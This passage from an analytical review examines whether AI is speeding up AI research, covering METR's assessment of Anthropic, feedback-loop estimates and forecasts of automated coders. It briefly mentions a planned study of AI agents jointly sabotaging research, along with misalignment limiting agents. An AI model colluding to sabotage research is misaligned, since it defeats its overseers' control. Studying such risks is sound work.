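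A correction of that size still matters when *r* is close to 1. Reducing the saving from 3.3 times (about 1.7 doublings) to 2.5 times (about 1.3) lowers *r* by roughly a quarter. An estimate of 1.2, which is enough for compounding, would become 0.9, which is too low.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after full automation, while Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partial automation is already enough for AI progress to sustain its own acceleration. In their model, better methods make AI more capable, more capable AI increases research effort, and more effort yields better methods. Acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of these three links multiply to more than 1.

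They assume that methods become three times as efficient each year while research inputs also triple, so the link from effort to methods has a strength of 1. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, which is an increase of roughly 15% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues test whether this is happening by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any productivity gain from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If researchers' output rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point raised output by about 9% (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is currently too weak, though it seems to be strengthening.

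The 9% is probably an overestimate, because the fourfold figure is probably too high and measures people's output rather than total research effort, which also depends on chips. But the gain per point may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points wouldn't show. If nearly all of the gain came in the last eight points, each of those points came with a 19% gain, which is above the threshold.

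The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that methods improve tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. Using that estimate in their formula instead of the threefold figure lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, which is below the 9%. The calculation therefore gives little assurance that the feedback is still too weak.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models that treat research effort as a single quantity. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than the person who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of automated research a chip can perform. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do limit progress, and if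 only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks.

Capability and efficiency each have a rate of return like *r*, and both returns must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating. Tadepalli estimates 3.45 for capability, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. That share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, and including them would probably lower the 49% figure.

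All these calculations hold the number of chips fixed, but better AI also brings in money, which buys more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that this economic feedback adds to the technological feedback, and that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. The economic feedback would be slower, because raising money and building data centres takes much longer than updating software.

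### Working backwards from a doubling

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) starts from METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic now improve about twice as fast as before, and asks how much AI must be speeding up the researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in that assessment or see its redacted evidence.

Capabilities depend on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. In the example from Anthropic's safety policy, both triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. Doubling the pace means growing 81-fold in a year. If training compute still only triples, methods have to improve 27-fold (3 × 3 × 3), which is three times the normal pace. Cotra puts the required speedup in methods at 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the overall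 acceleration are uncertain.

Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. Cotra gives the two roughly equal weights in a Cobb-Douglas formula, so the speedup in labour has to be the square of the speedup in methods. Finding methods 2 to 3 times faster therefore requires labour to speed up 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the necessary labour speedup may be about 10 times after several months, with a lot of uncertainty in both directions. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times.

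A tenfold speedup helps research more than a tenfold increase in staff, because people working in parallel get in each other's way. Cotra compares the speedup to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else.

The effect of faster research on AI progress depends on how much of normal progress comes from better methods. If that share is *m*, methods have to improve 1 + 1/*m* times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. That is 3 times as fast when methods account for half of normal progress, and about 2.3 times when they account for three quarters.

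The weights on labour and compute matter more. OpenAI's survey implies a weight of 0.41 on labour, which raises the required speedup in labour from 4–9 times to 5–14 times. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If companies spend efficiently, an input's share of spending equals its weight in the formula, so labour's weight would be about one third and the required speedup would be 8–27 times.

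Cobb-Douglas may be the wrong model. If labour replaces compute more easily (σ = 2), a labour speedup of 3.3 to 6 times is enough to produce the doubling. If σ is 0.5 and labour and compute have equal weights, no amount of labour can make methods improve more than twice as fast. So if the doubling is real and faster labour caused it, compute cannot have been a very tight bottleneck so far.

AI can also get more out of each chip, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in TasteVal. If AI made all of a company's experiment compute twice as productive, labour would need to speed up only 2 to 4.5 times under Cotra's formula.

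The allowance for harder ideas is very sensitive to how much faster methods improve. Suppose *r* is 1, and both methods and research effort normally triple in a year. If methods keep improving at twice the normal pace, they improve ninefold in a year, so research effort has to grow ninefold too. Ordinary growth in staff and chips supplies a factor of three, so AI must supply another three, or about 1.7 in six months. Squaring that to get the increase in labour gives 3, so the initial fourfold speedup has to become twelvefold within half a year. Anthropic's staff report something close to this. If methods improve at three times the normal pace, the same calculation requires an initial ninefold speedup to become 81-fold, and nobody claims a speedup that large.

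The top of Cotra's range for methods is therefore hard to believe unless diminishing returns are mild. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic. That is some evidence that diminishing returns are mild, but outsiders can't see most of what METR based its conclusions on.

Cotra's formula can also be used to check the uplift figures. The surveys and experiments discussed above suggest that researchers get at most about three times as much done with AI. Under the formula, tripling labour makes methods improve 1.7 times as fast (the square root of 3), and capabilities about 1.4 times as fast if methods supply half of normal progress. Either uplift has risen far above threefold since the spring, or part of the doubling came from something other than faster labour, such as better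 experiments.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes about them, expects friction to keep AI progress from taking off. In *Lossy self-improvement*, an early 2026 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but argues that the more agents and computing power a company adds, the more of their effort is wasted.

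Some of the speedup in research work doesn't carry over to AI progress because agents do best when they can optimise a single number, such as the loss on a test text. A good general model has to do well on many measures at once, and a change that improves one often harms another. Lambert thinks that over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without damaging the model's other abilities. Agents in PostTrainBench avoided this problem because they worked on one benchmark at a time.

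Cunningham and colleagues describe a related effect, in which AI improves only some parts of a training system. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its full speed, even perfect code can only double the program's speed. AI could make quick gains on such parts and then stall, producing a temporary burst of progress rather than a lasting acceleration.

Lambert also expects diminishing returns from running many agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from directing three or four agents, and some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Agents can now delegate to other agents, which eases that limit. Delegation doesn't solve another problem Lambert raises, that copies of similar models tend to have similar ideas. Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models supports this concern, because its agents made much less progress when people didn't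 give them different starting points.

Training time can limit AI progress even when research speeds up. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. At three months per run, a company that trains each generation from scratch could produce at most four successive generations a year. It might avoid the wait by repeatedly training the same model further, but nobody knows how much improvement that can produce.

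Lambert concludes that progress will look "more linear than exponential". He gives good reasons to expect *r* to be lower than a simple model suggests, but he doesn't estimate how much lower, and progress can still compound despite a lot of waste if the gains are large enough. Whether progress looks linear also depends on the measure, since a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponds to exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI can finish.

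### Better methods, found with more chips

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan of Anthropic wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations each. Public estimates of this number had typically been too high.

Eth and Davidson had estimated that the most powerful systems of early 2025 were trained with close to 10²⁶ operations. Training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, leading models would have reached around 10²⁷ by late 2026. Instead, Anthropic made much better models with about as much compute as before, or less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) says the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to that post points out that "most" still allows for the possibility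 that the strongest Claude models used more.

If Anthropic's training runs hardly grew, larger runs can't account for much of the benefit of its recent methods. Davidson's correction to *r* should then be small, which strengthens the case that software alone can drive rapid progress.

Yet Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a company can train its final model with relatively little compute after using far more on the experiments that showed how. If experiments use nine times as much compute as final training runs, as the estimate for OpenAI suggests, the experiments behind a model trained with 10²⁶ operations used almost 10²⁷.

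One of Kaplan's two points lowers the speedup required in Cotra's calculation, and the other raises it. If methods supply three quarters of normal progress, they have to improve only 2.3 times as fast for capabilities to improve twice as fast. But if compute matters twice as much as labour in finding better methods, labour has to speed up by the cube of that factor, or nearly 13 times. Researchers would then need slightly more help from AI than Cotra estimated, even though better methods matter more than bigger training runs.

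## Is AI already speeding up AI progress?

Cotra's calculation assumes that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, and that AI is the main reason. The best evidence for both is METR's assessment of the company, published on 5 November 2026. Public data support the faster pace fairly well, but the claim that AI is the main reason depends much more on evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published report.

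### What METR did at Anthropic

While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's performance.

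METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, though Anthropic gave it free tokens for the work. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that rival developers could use it to move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it was free to publish. That may be true, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations remain quite uncertain about it, so publishing everything might not settle the matter.

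### Two lines and a ratio

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the index that combines many benchmark scores into one. It compared how fast the scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. The simplest way to do this is to fit two straight lines that meet in October 2025. If *t* is the number of years after that date (negative for earlier models), the lines are:

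score = *a* + *b* × *t* before October 2025

score = *a* + *k* × *b* × *t* after October 2025

Here *a* is the score at the break, *b* is the older rate in points per year, and *k* is the speedup. METR estimates a speedup of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of alternative fits to METR's graph, gives the newer line a slope of about 29 points a year, which implies a slope of about 15 for the older line. At the newer rate, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it had previously made in almost two.

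The speedup is a ratio, so an error in either line changes it. If the older rate had been 18 points a year, the same recent scores would give a speedup of only 1.6. METR tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data and got speedups ranging from 1.1, which is barely any speedup, to 2.9.

Choosing the date of the break can also mislead, since Ho and colleagues often found changes of pace that weren't there when they searched simulated data for them. But nostalgebraist notes that the change in Anthropic's case also appears in the public Epoch Capabilities Index, so it doesn't depend on Anthropic's private scores.

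The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR offers two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Another possibility is that the industry's earlier rate was already high, because OpenAI's models had begun improving faster in 2024, during METR's baseline period. In that case, 1.4 could be right for the industry and 1.9 for Anthropic.

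Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though neither 1.3 nor 3 times would be surprising. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this view.

### A jump or a steeper slope?

A single exceptional model can make progress look faster than it is. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, belongs to a family of bigger models than Anthropic's Opus line, and it scored far above its predecessors. Claude Opus 4.7, released at about the same time, fit the earlier trend. Perhaps Anthropic got a one-time gain from training a bigger model, while its methods kept improving at the usual pace.

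As an invented example, suppose scores rise by 15 points a year throughout, except for a jump of 7 points six months after the supposed break, and Anthropic releases models evenly over the year. Fitting two joined lines to the scores would then give a speedup of about 1.5, although the slope never changed.

Scores from later models can help distinguish a one-time jump from a steeper slope. Progress would return to 15 points a year after a jump but stay at 29 if the slope had changed. The two forecasts differ by only 2.3 points after two months, which noise could easily hide, but by 7 points after six months. Unreleased models help because they extend the curve past Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could support the case for a single jump, but that the internal models rule it out. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7, in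 an earlier Anthropic system card (the safety document published with a model), to 1.9.

The internal models add less information than the same number of unrelated models would. dprkay points out that two of them share dates with public models, and thinks each pair is two versions of the same model. The models in each pair differ by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new rate.

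dprkay also tried combining the two explanations. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a steeper slope fits the graph well.

| Fit | Speedup |
|---|---|
| METR, Anthropic's models, no jump | 1.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos Preview, then a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, jump, with the new slope starting ten weeks after an early Mythos Preview | 1.69 |

The jump therefore explains only some of the measured speedup. Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence against a speedup than it first appears, because later Opus models improved quickly. When dprkay left out every Mythos model, the trend for the others still reached about 35 points a year. Some of that improvement may be catching up, since Anthropic could train Opus models on the outputs of the stronger Mythos models. Opus 4.7 may also have scored low because Anthropic spent relatively little compute on it.

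dprkay concludes that the current pace is about twice the old one, but that it was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. The data are noisy enough that a smooth curve, or even a single straight line, could lie behind them. Even so, a real speedup of somewhere between 1.5 and 2 times seems the most likely reading of the public evidence.

### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a larger part when the acceleration began in late 2025. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speedup caused by AI. This is close to 2^0.8, a calculation that assumes the effects of AI and the other causes multiply.

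Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for the 80% figure, so readers can judge it only from the unredacted evidence. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the acceleration. It would be hard to be confident of this without access to Anthropic's records. Anthropic's estimates of how much of its research Claude leads also rose steeply during 2026, so AI's role was growing quickly while progress was fast.

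Staff testimony is more mixed. Researchers at Anthropic informally report that AI speeds up their work about twelvefold, but people have badly misjudged how much AI helps them before. According to dprkay, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring as a major factor, and one of them considered it the biggest. Another researcher preferred a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted. Hiring can explain faster progress only if hiring itself accelerated, because ordinary staff growth already contributed to the earlier rate of progress. METR had the headcount data to check whether it had.

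The public uplift figures support a share smaller than 80%. Under Cotra's formula, a threefold uplift makes AI progress only about 1.4 times as fast, a little under half of a doubling.

METR's finding also surprised people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Less than three months before METR's report, Lifland and colleagues had published forecasts in which even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speedup of 1.7 times by November. A sceptic can reasonably ask for strong evidence for a result that seemed so unlikely. But Mowshowitz writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either, so they weren't just confirming what they already believed.

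### The case for a late gain from reinforcement learning

nostalgebraist argues that Anthropic is getting the same boost that OpenAI got in 2024, when OpenAI began training reasoning models with reinforcement learning on a large scale. No one credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup. Anthropic's came about a year later, and its models' scores have followed a roughly straight line since.

If reasoning had doubled the pace in 2024 and AI researchers had doubled it again in 2025, the industry's best models should now be improving about four times as fast as they did originally. nostalgebraist sees no sign of this. Each company has doubled its pace once, and Anthropic has moved ahead mainly because its earlier rate was slightly higher than OpenAI's.

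The shape of the data also fits this explanation. Epoch AI compared reasoning models with other models across the industry and found both a one-off jump and a steeper trend. dprkay's best description of Anthropic's recent models has the same two features. Evidence from OpenAI also supports the explanation. Its researchers now run several agents each, yet when METR compared the capability index with OpenAI's training loss, it found no new acceleration in the index in 2026. If agents were enough to double the pace at Anthropic, we would expect at least some effect at OpenAI.

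The main weakness of this explanation is timing. Anthropic was already gaining from reinforcement learning by early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7 points above its predecessor with almost the same pretraining loss, so nostalgebraist has to suppose that Anthropic only reached a large enough scale late that year. That is possible, and METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule it out, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without making its total grow faster. METR saw how much compute Anthropic used in each kind of training, so it could consider this possibility, but outsiders can't see what it found.

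METR and nostalgebraist disagree more about what sustains the acceleration now than about how it began. METR accepts that non-AI factors probably mattered in late 2025. A gain from reinforcement learning could then have faded as AI's contribution grew, but the total would have stayed constant only by coincidence. In one calculation, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May 2026. If the overall speedup was already 1.9 then, other factors must have contributed a factor of about 1.6 (1.9 / 1.2). For AI to contribute a factor of 1.7 to a twofold speedup by November, the contribution from those other factors must have shrunk to about 1.2.

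dprkay's version needs no such coincidence. If the overall speedup rose from 1.5 times to 2, other factors supplied about 1.25 in May and 1.2 in November, and AI accounts for nearly all the change. The published data are too noisy to show whether the pace rose like this. AI probably does account for a substantial part of today's acceleration, given how much work Claude now does at Anthropic, but the public evidence doesn't establish a figure as high as 80%.

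Runaway progress would still be possible even if AI did not cause the speed-up in AI progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reasons that if research labour did not speed up much, the same effort must be producing more progress than before. That would strengthen the feedback loop once AI does all the research, because each improvement in AI researchers would produce more progress. Davidson still thinks the evidence leaves it unclear whether progress would keep accelerating.

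### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier pace of progress, with automation plausibly a major cause. In May, before the pace came close to that level, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. The staff survey was small, the report counted a missing answer as a "no", and the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely.

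In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

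METR was right about the wording of the public sentence, which gave a clear "not yet" even though the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which is meant as an early warning.

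In the first week of November, Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's report with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already met it.

On the numbers alone, yes and no are about equally likely, since METR's estimate is 1.9 and its interval extends well to either side of 2. The policy's wording favours Cotra's view because it requires only an expected doubling, and AI need not be responsible for all of it. If METR's judgement about the cause is roughly right, Anthropic has probably met the threshold or is about to.

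The policy's baseline can be the fastest pace Anthropic has sustained without significant help from AI. If nostalgebraist is right that reinforcement learning, not AI assistance, produced the faster pace after October 2025, that pace could become the new baseline. Anthropic would then have to double its speed again to reach the threshold.

A safety rule that measures speedup against a moving baseline can hide a steady acceleration. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), a proposal for making companies' thresholds comparable, recommends measuring against a fixed period for this reason. If progress becomes 1.4 times as fast every year, no year is twice as fast as the one before, but progress is 1.96 times as fast as at the start after two years and 2.7 times after three. Anthropic's policy partly avoids this problem by excluding periods when AI helped significantly, but the baseline then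 depends on when AI began to help significantly, which is disputed.

### What would separate the explanations

OpenAI is the clearest test case. It has already had its boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, so nostalgebraist's explanation gives no reason to expect its progress to speed up again. If OpenAI's scores on the capability index also start rising much faster as its agents take over more research, without a comparable jump in compute, help from AI becomes the better explanation for both companies.

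Anthropic's next few models will provide more evidence. A one-off change in training should leave the new trend line straight until its benefits run out, while growing help from AI should bend it upwards unless research gets harder just as quickly. If the pace rose steadily from twice the old rate to three times over the coming year, Anthropic's best score would gain about 38 points, compared with 30 if the pace stayed at twice the old rate. Publishing separate scores for the Mythos and Opus families would keep another change in model size from distorting the trend.

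The timing of past changes would also help identify the cause of the acceleration. If AI is the cause, progress should speed up some time after researchers get a better model, since they have to learn to use it and then train something with the results. dprkay guesses that improvements in pretraining take three to six months to show up. If large-scale reinforcement learning is the cause, the acceleration should follow the increase in that kind of training. Anthropic could distinguish these patterns by publishing dated figures for its internal use of each model and for the share of compute it gave to reinforcement learning.

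METR has seen much of this information. Anthropic withholds it because competitors could use it. That is a better reason for hiding this autumn's training methods than last year's compute shares. Anthropic could release the older figures after a delay. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress demand the full report.

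## How do forecasters get from a curve to a date?

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings on Anthropic, the *AI 2027* team forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, the team's most bullish member, had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%. Other forecasters who read the same findings expect a longer wait. The forecasters disagree partly about what METR found and partly about how to turn a trend into a date, which requires several judgements that the data don't settle.

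### From 16 hours to a working year

A trend forecast has five steps:

1. Choose a measure of ability, such as the time horizon.
2. Fit a curve to past scores.
3. Decide what score would amount to the ability in question, such as automating AI research.
4. Extend the curve until it reaches that score.
5. Adjust the date for whatever the measure leaves out.

If the measure doubles at a steady rate, extending the curve is simple:

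waiting time = doubling time × log₂(score needed / current score)

Suppose the best model had a 50% horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, roughly METR's minimum estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings away. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 7 doublings. The table uses doubling times of 105 days, which is close to the recent pace, and 196 days, which is METR's trend since 2019.

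| Horizon needed | Doubling every 105 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| One work-month | March 2027 | January 2028 |
| One work-year | Spring 2028 | End of 2029 |

METR's interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the horizon doubles every 105 days, it reaches a work-year in June 2028 starting from 8.5 hours, or in September 2027 starting from 55. A more than sixfold uncertainty about the current horizon therefore moves the date by only nine months. Requiring a work-year instead of a work-month moves it by a year at the faster rate and by almost two years at the slower one.

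The doubling time also depends on when the forecaster estimates it. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Five months later, METR's revised tasks gave 89 days for the period since 2024.

Forecasters can also replace the starting point with a later measurement. By November 2026, the best models could reportedly finish tasks that take people about a working week, and that length was doubling every 3.6 months. If the forecast starts from 40 hours in that month, the horizon reaches a work-month in summer 2027 and a work-year in summer 2028, a few months later than in the faster column. METR used new tasks for that measurement, so the difference doesn't show that progress slowed.

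### How long a horizon is enough?

No one knows how long a horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, considers it unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. Forecasters who use the measure still have to pick a number. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. The cut removes 1.6 doublings, which at his estimate of four months per doubling brings the date forward by about six months, even if the curve stays the same.

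Kokotajlo argues for a finite target because AI doesn't have to manage the longest jobs at the start. If it improves fast enough, its horizon will stay ahead of the tasks it needs to do next. Lifland, who forecasts with Kokotajlo, admitted in an AI Futures Project comment to not fully understanding this reasoning. Lifland guessed that the biggest remaining difference between their forecasts was "a pure vibes-level difference" about where coding agents were heading.

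The right target also depends on the kind of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are around 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. On randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies, horizons seem to be two or three times shorter than METR's. At 105 days per doubling, a twentyfold difference equals about 15 months of progress, and a threefold difference about five and a half months. A forecaster predicting the automation of a company's ordinary work should therefore add a few months to the dates in the table, but could subtract more than a year if the forecast is only about optimising a clearly scored program.

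METR tried a more direct approach by asking what its own staff would do with a better model. *We spent 2 hours working in the future* (Kwa, 2026) describes an exercise in which a manager and two researchers pretended to have AI with a 200-hour horizon, which METR expected real models to reach in 12 to 18 months. They assumed the rest of the world still had the technology of February 2026, when the best horizon was about 12 hours. They simulated two days of their normal work, recording in a spreadsheet what they and their agents did each hour. Kwa, as game master, decided how well the agents did on tasks that were hard to check.

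Most participants estimated that they got three to five times as much done as they would have with the real models of February. Agents implemented their ideas before they had time to develop them, and they spent their days writing down goals and trying to understand results. By the second day, one researcher was spending all their time understanding what the other two participants' agents had built.

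Kwa then sketched a future study of whether several agents could sabotage research together. The study would take about 42 days, including 14 for an AI company to review the findings and 10 for staff to get access to an unreleased model. Excluding test runs, agents would work for only about eight hours of that time. Tom Cunningham, who took part, thought agents could reduce these delays by predicting colleagues' comments and survey results, so that people sent work out for review only when it was nearly finished.

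So a 200-hour horizon might greatly speed up research without replacing the researchers. Kwa warns that the estimates may be too high because participants were optimistic, and the participants were imagining work at METR, not at an AI company. Kwa's rough rule is that productivity grows in proportion to the horizon raised to the power of 0.39, which assumes that a horizon 17 times longer makes people three times as productive.

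Extending that rule gives only a rough target. Suppose automating research means working ten times as fast as in February 2026. The horizon would then have to reach about 4,400 hours, or more than two working years. If the participants' higher guess of five times is right, about 700 hours would be enough. The two guesses put the date nine months apart at the faster doubling rate and about a year and a half apart at the slower one.

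### The curve in *AI 2027*

The dates so far assume that the doubling time never changes. *AI 2027*'s timelines model also allowed for faster growth, in which each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. An infinite number of these doublings takes 40 months in total (4 / 0.1), so the horizon becomes infinite by then, whether it starts at one minute or one week.

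Critics objected that choosing such a curve largely fixes the answer in advance, and that the data at the time gave little reason to choose it. The case for some kind of bend is stronger. An AI system that could do everything people can do would have no length of task at which it usually failed, so its horizon would be infinite, which steady doubling never reaches. But forecasters also need to know when the curve should start to bend and how sharply, and they can't work out either from this argument.

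The forecasters also used their own judgment alongside the model's output. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says the scenario's overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's December 2028, to allow for unnoticed mistakes in the model.

### A model with 33 parameters

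The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier model in December 2025. It simulates feedback from automation in two stages. At first, rising effective compute speeds up research by letting AI do more of the coding. Once AI has automated coding, its improving research taste also speeds up research. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier one did, largely because it gave a smaller speedup before that point.

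The model originally used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. One parameter controls whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier. Changing it could move the forecast date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). This is the largest effect of any choice discussed here, and the data on horizons are too limited to determine the parameter's value.

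Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other measures in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and they prefer the one called coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they subtract 1 and assume that the rest grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

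Uncertainty about the target matters much less here. If an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 32, as the full model suggests, the date moves back by less than four months. Uncertainty about the current uplift matters more. The same calculation gives spring 2030 if the current uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and September 2027 if it is 4, the figure from Anthropic's staff survey.

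The five-month doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys suggest that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which would mean doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date, and Kokotajlo lengthens it further in deference to colleagues who think growth is slower. The first figure was a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second was a geometric mean from a different survey, so part of the rise may come from differences in who answered and how Anthropic averaged the answers.

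The other new measure is the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. Kokotajlo got similar dates from horizons, uplift and revenue. This agreement is mildly reassuring, although the forecasters concede that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views.

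Their August forecasts for an automated coder were still far apart.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Lifland adds time for unknown mistakes in the model and for possible shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model was too confident, and lowered its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. Halstead also said uplift might grow more slowly once poor judgement or misalignment, rather than technical skill, limits agents.

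The group also uses a method that needs no curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared events with the scenario and estimated in February that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's year-long progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the estimate to about 75%, which put the automated coder in mid-2027. This method can correct only the scenario's speed, because it keeps the scenario's assumption about which abilities lead to which.

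### A model with eight parameters

Kwa built a much simpler version of the AI Futures Model in February 2026. It has two main equations:

*f* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*v*(ln(*CS*) − ln *E*)))

d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

The first equation gives *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. *C* is computing power and *S* is the efficiency of methods, so *CS* is effective compute. *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* is how readily further gains in effective compute lead to more automation.

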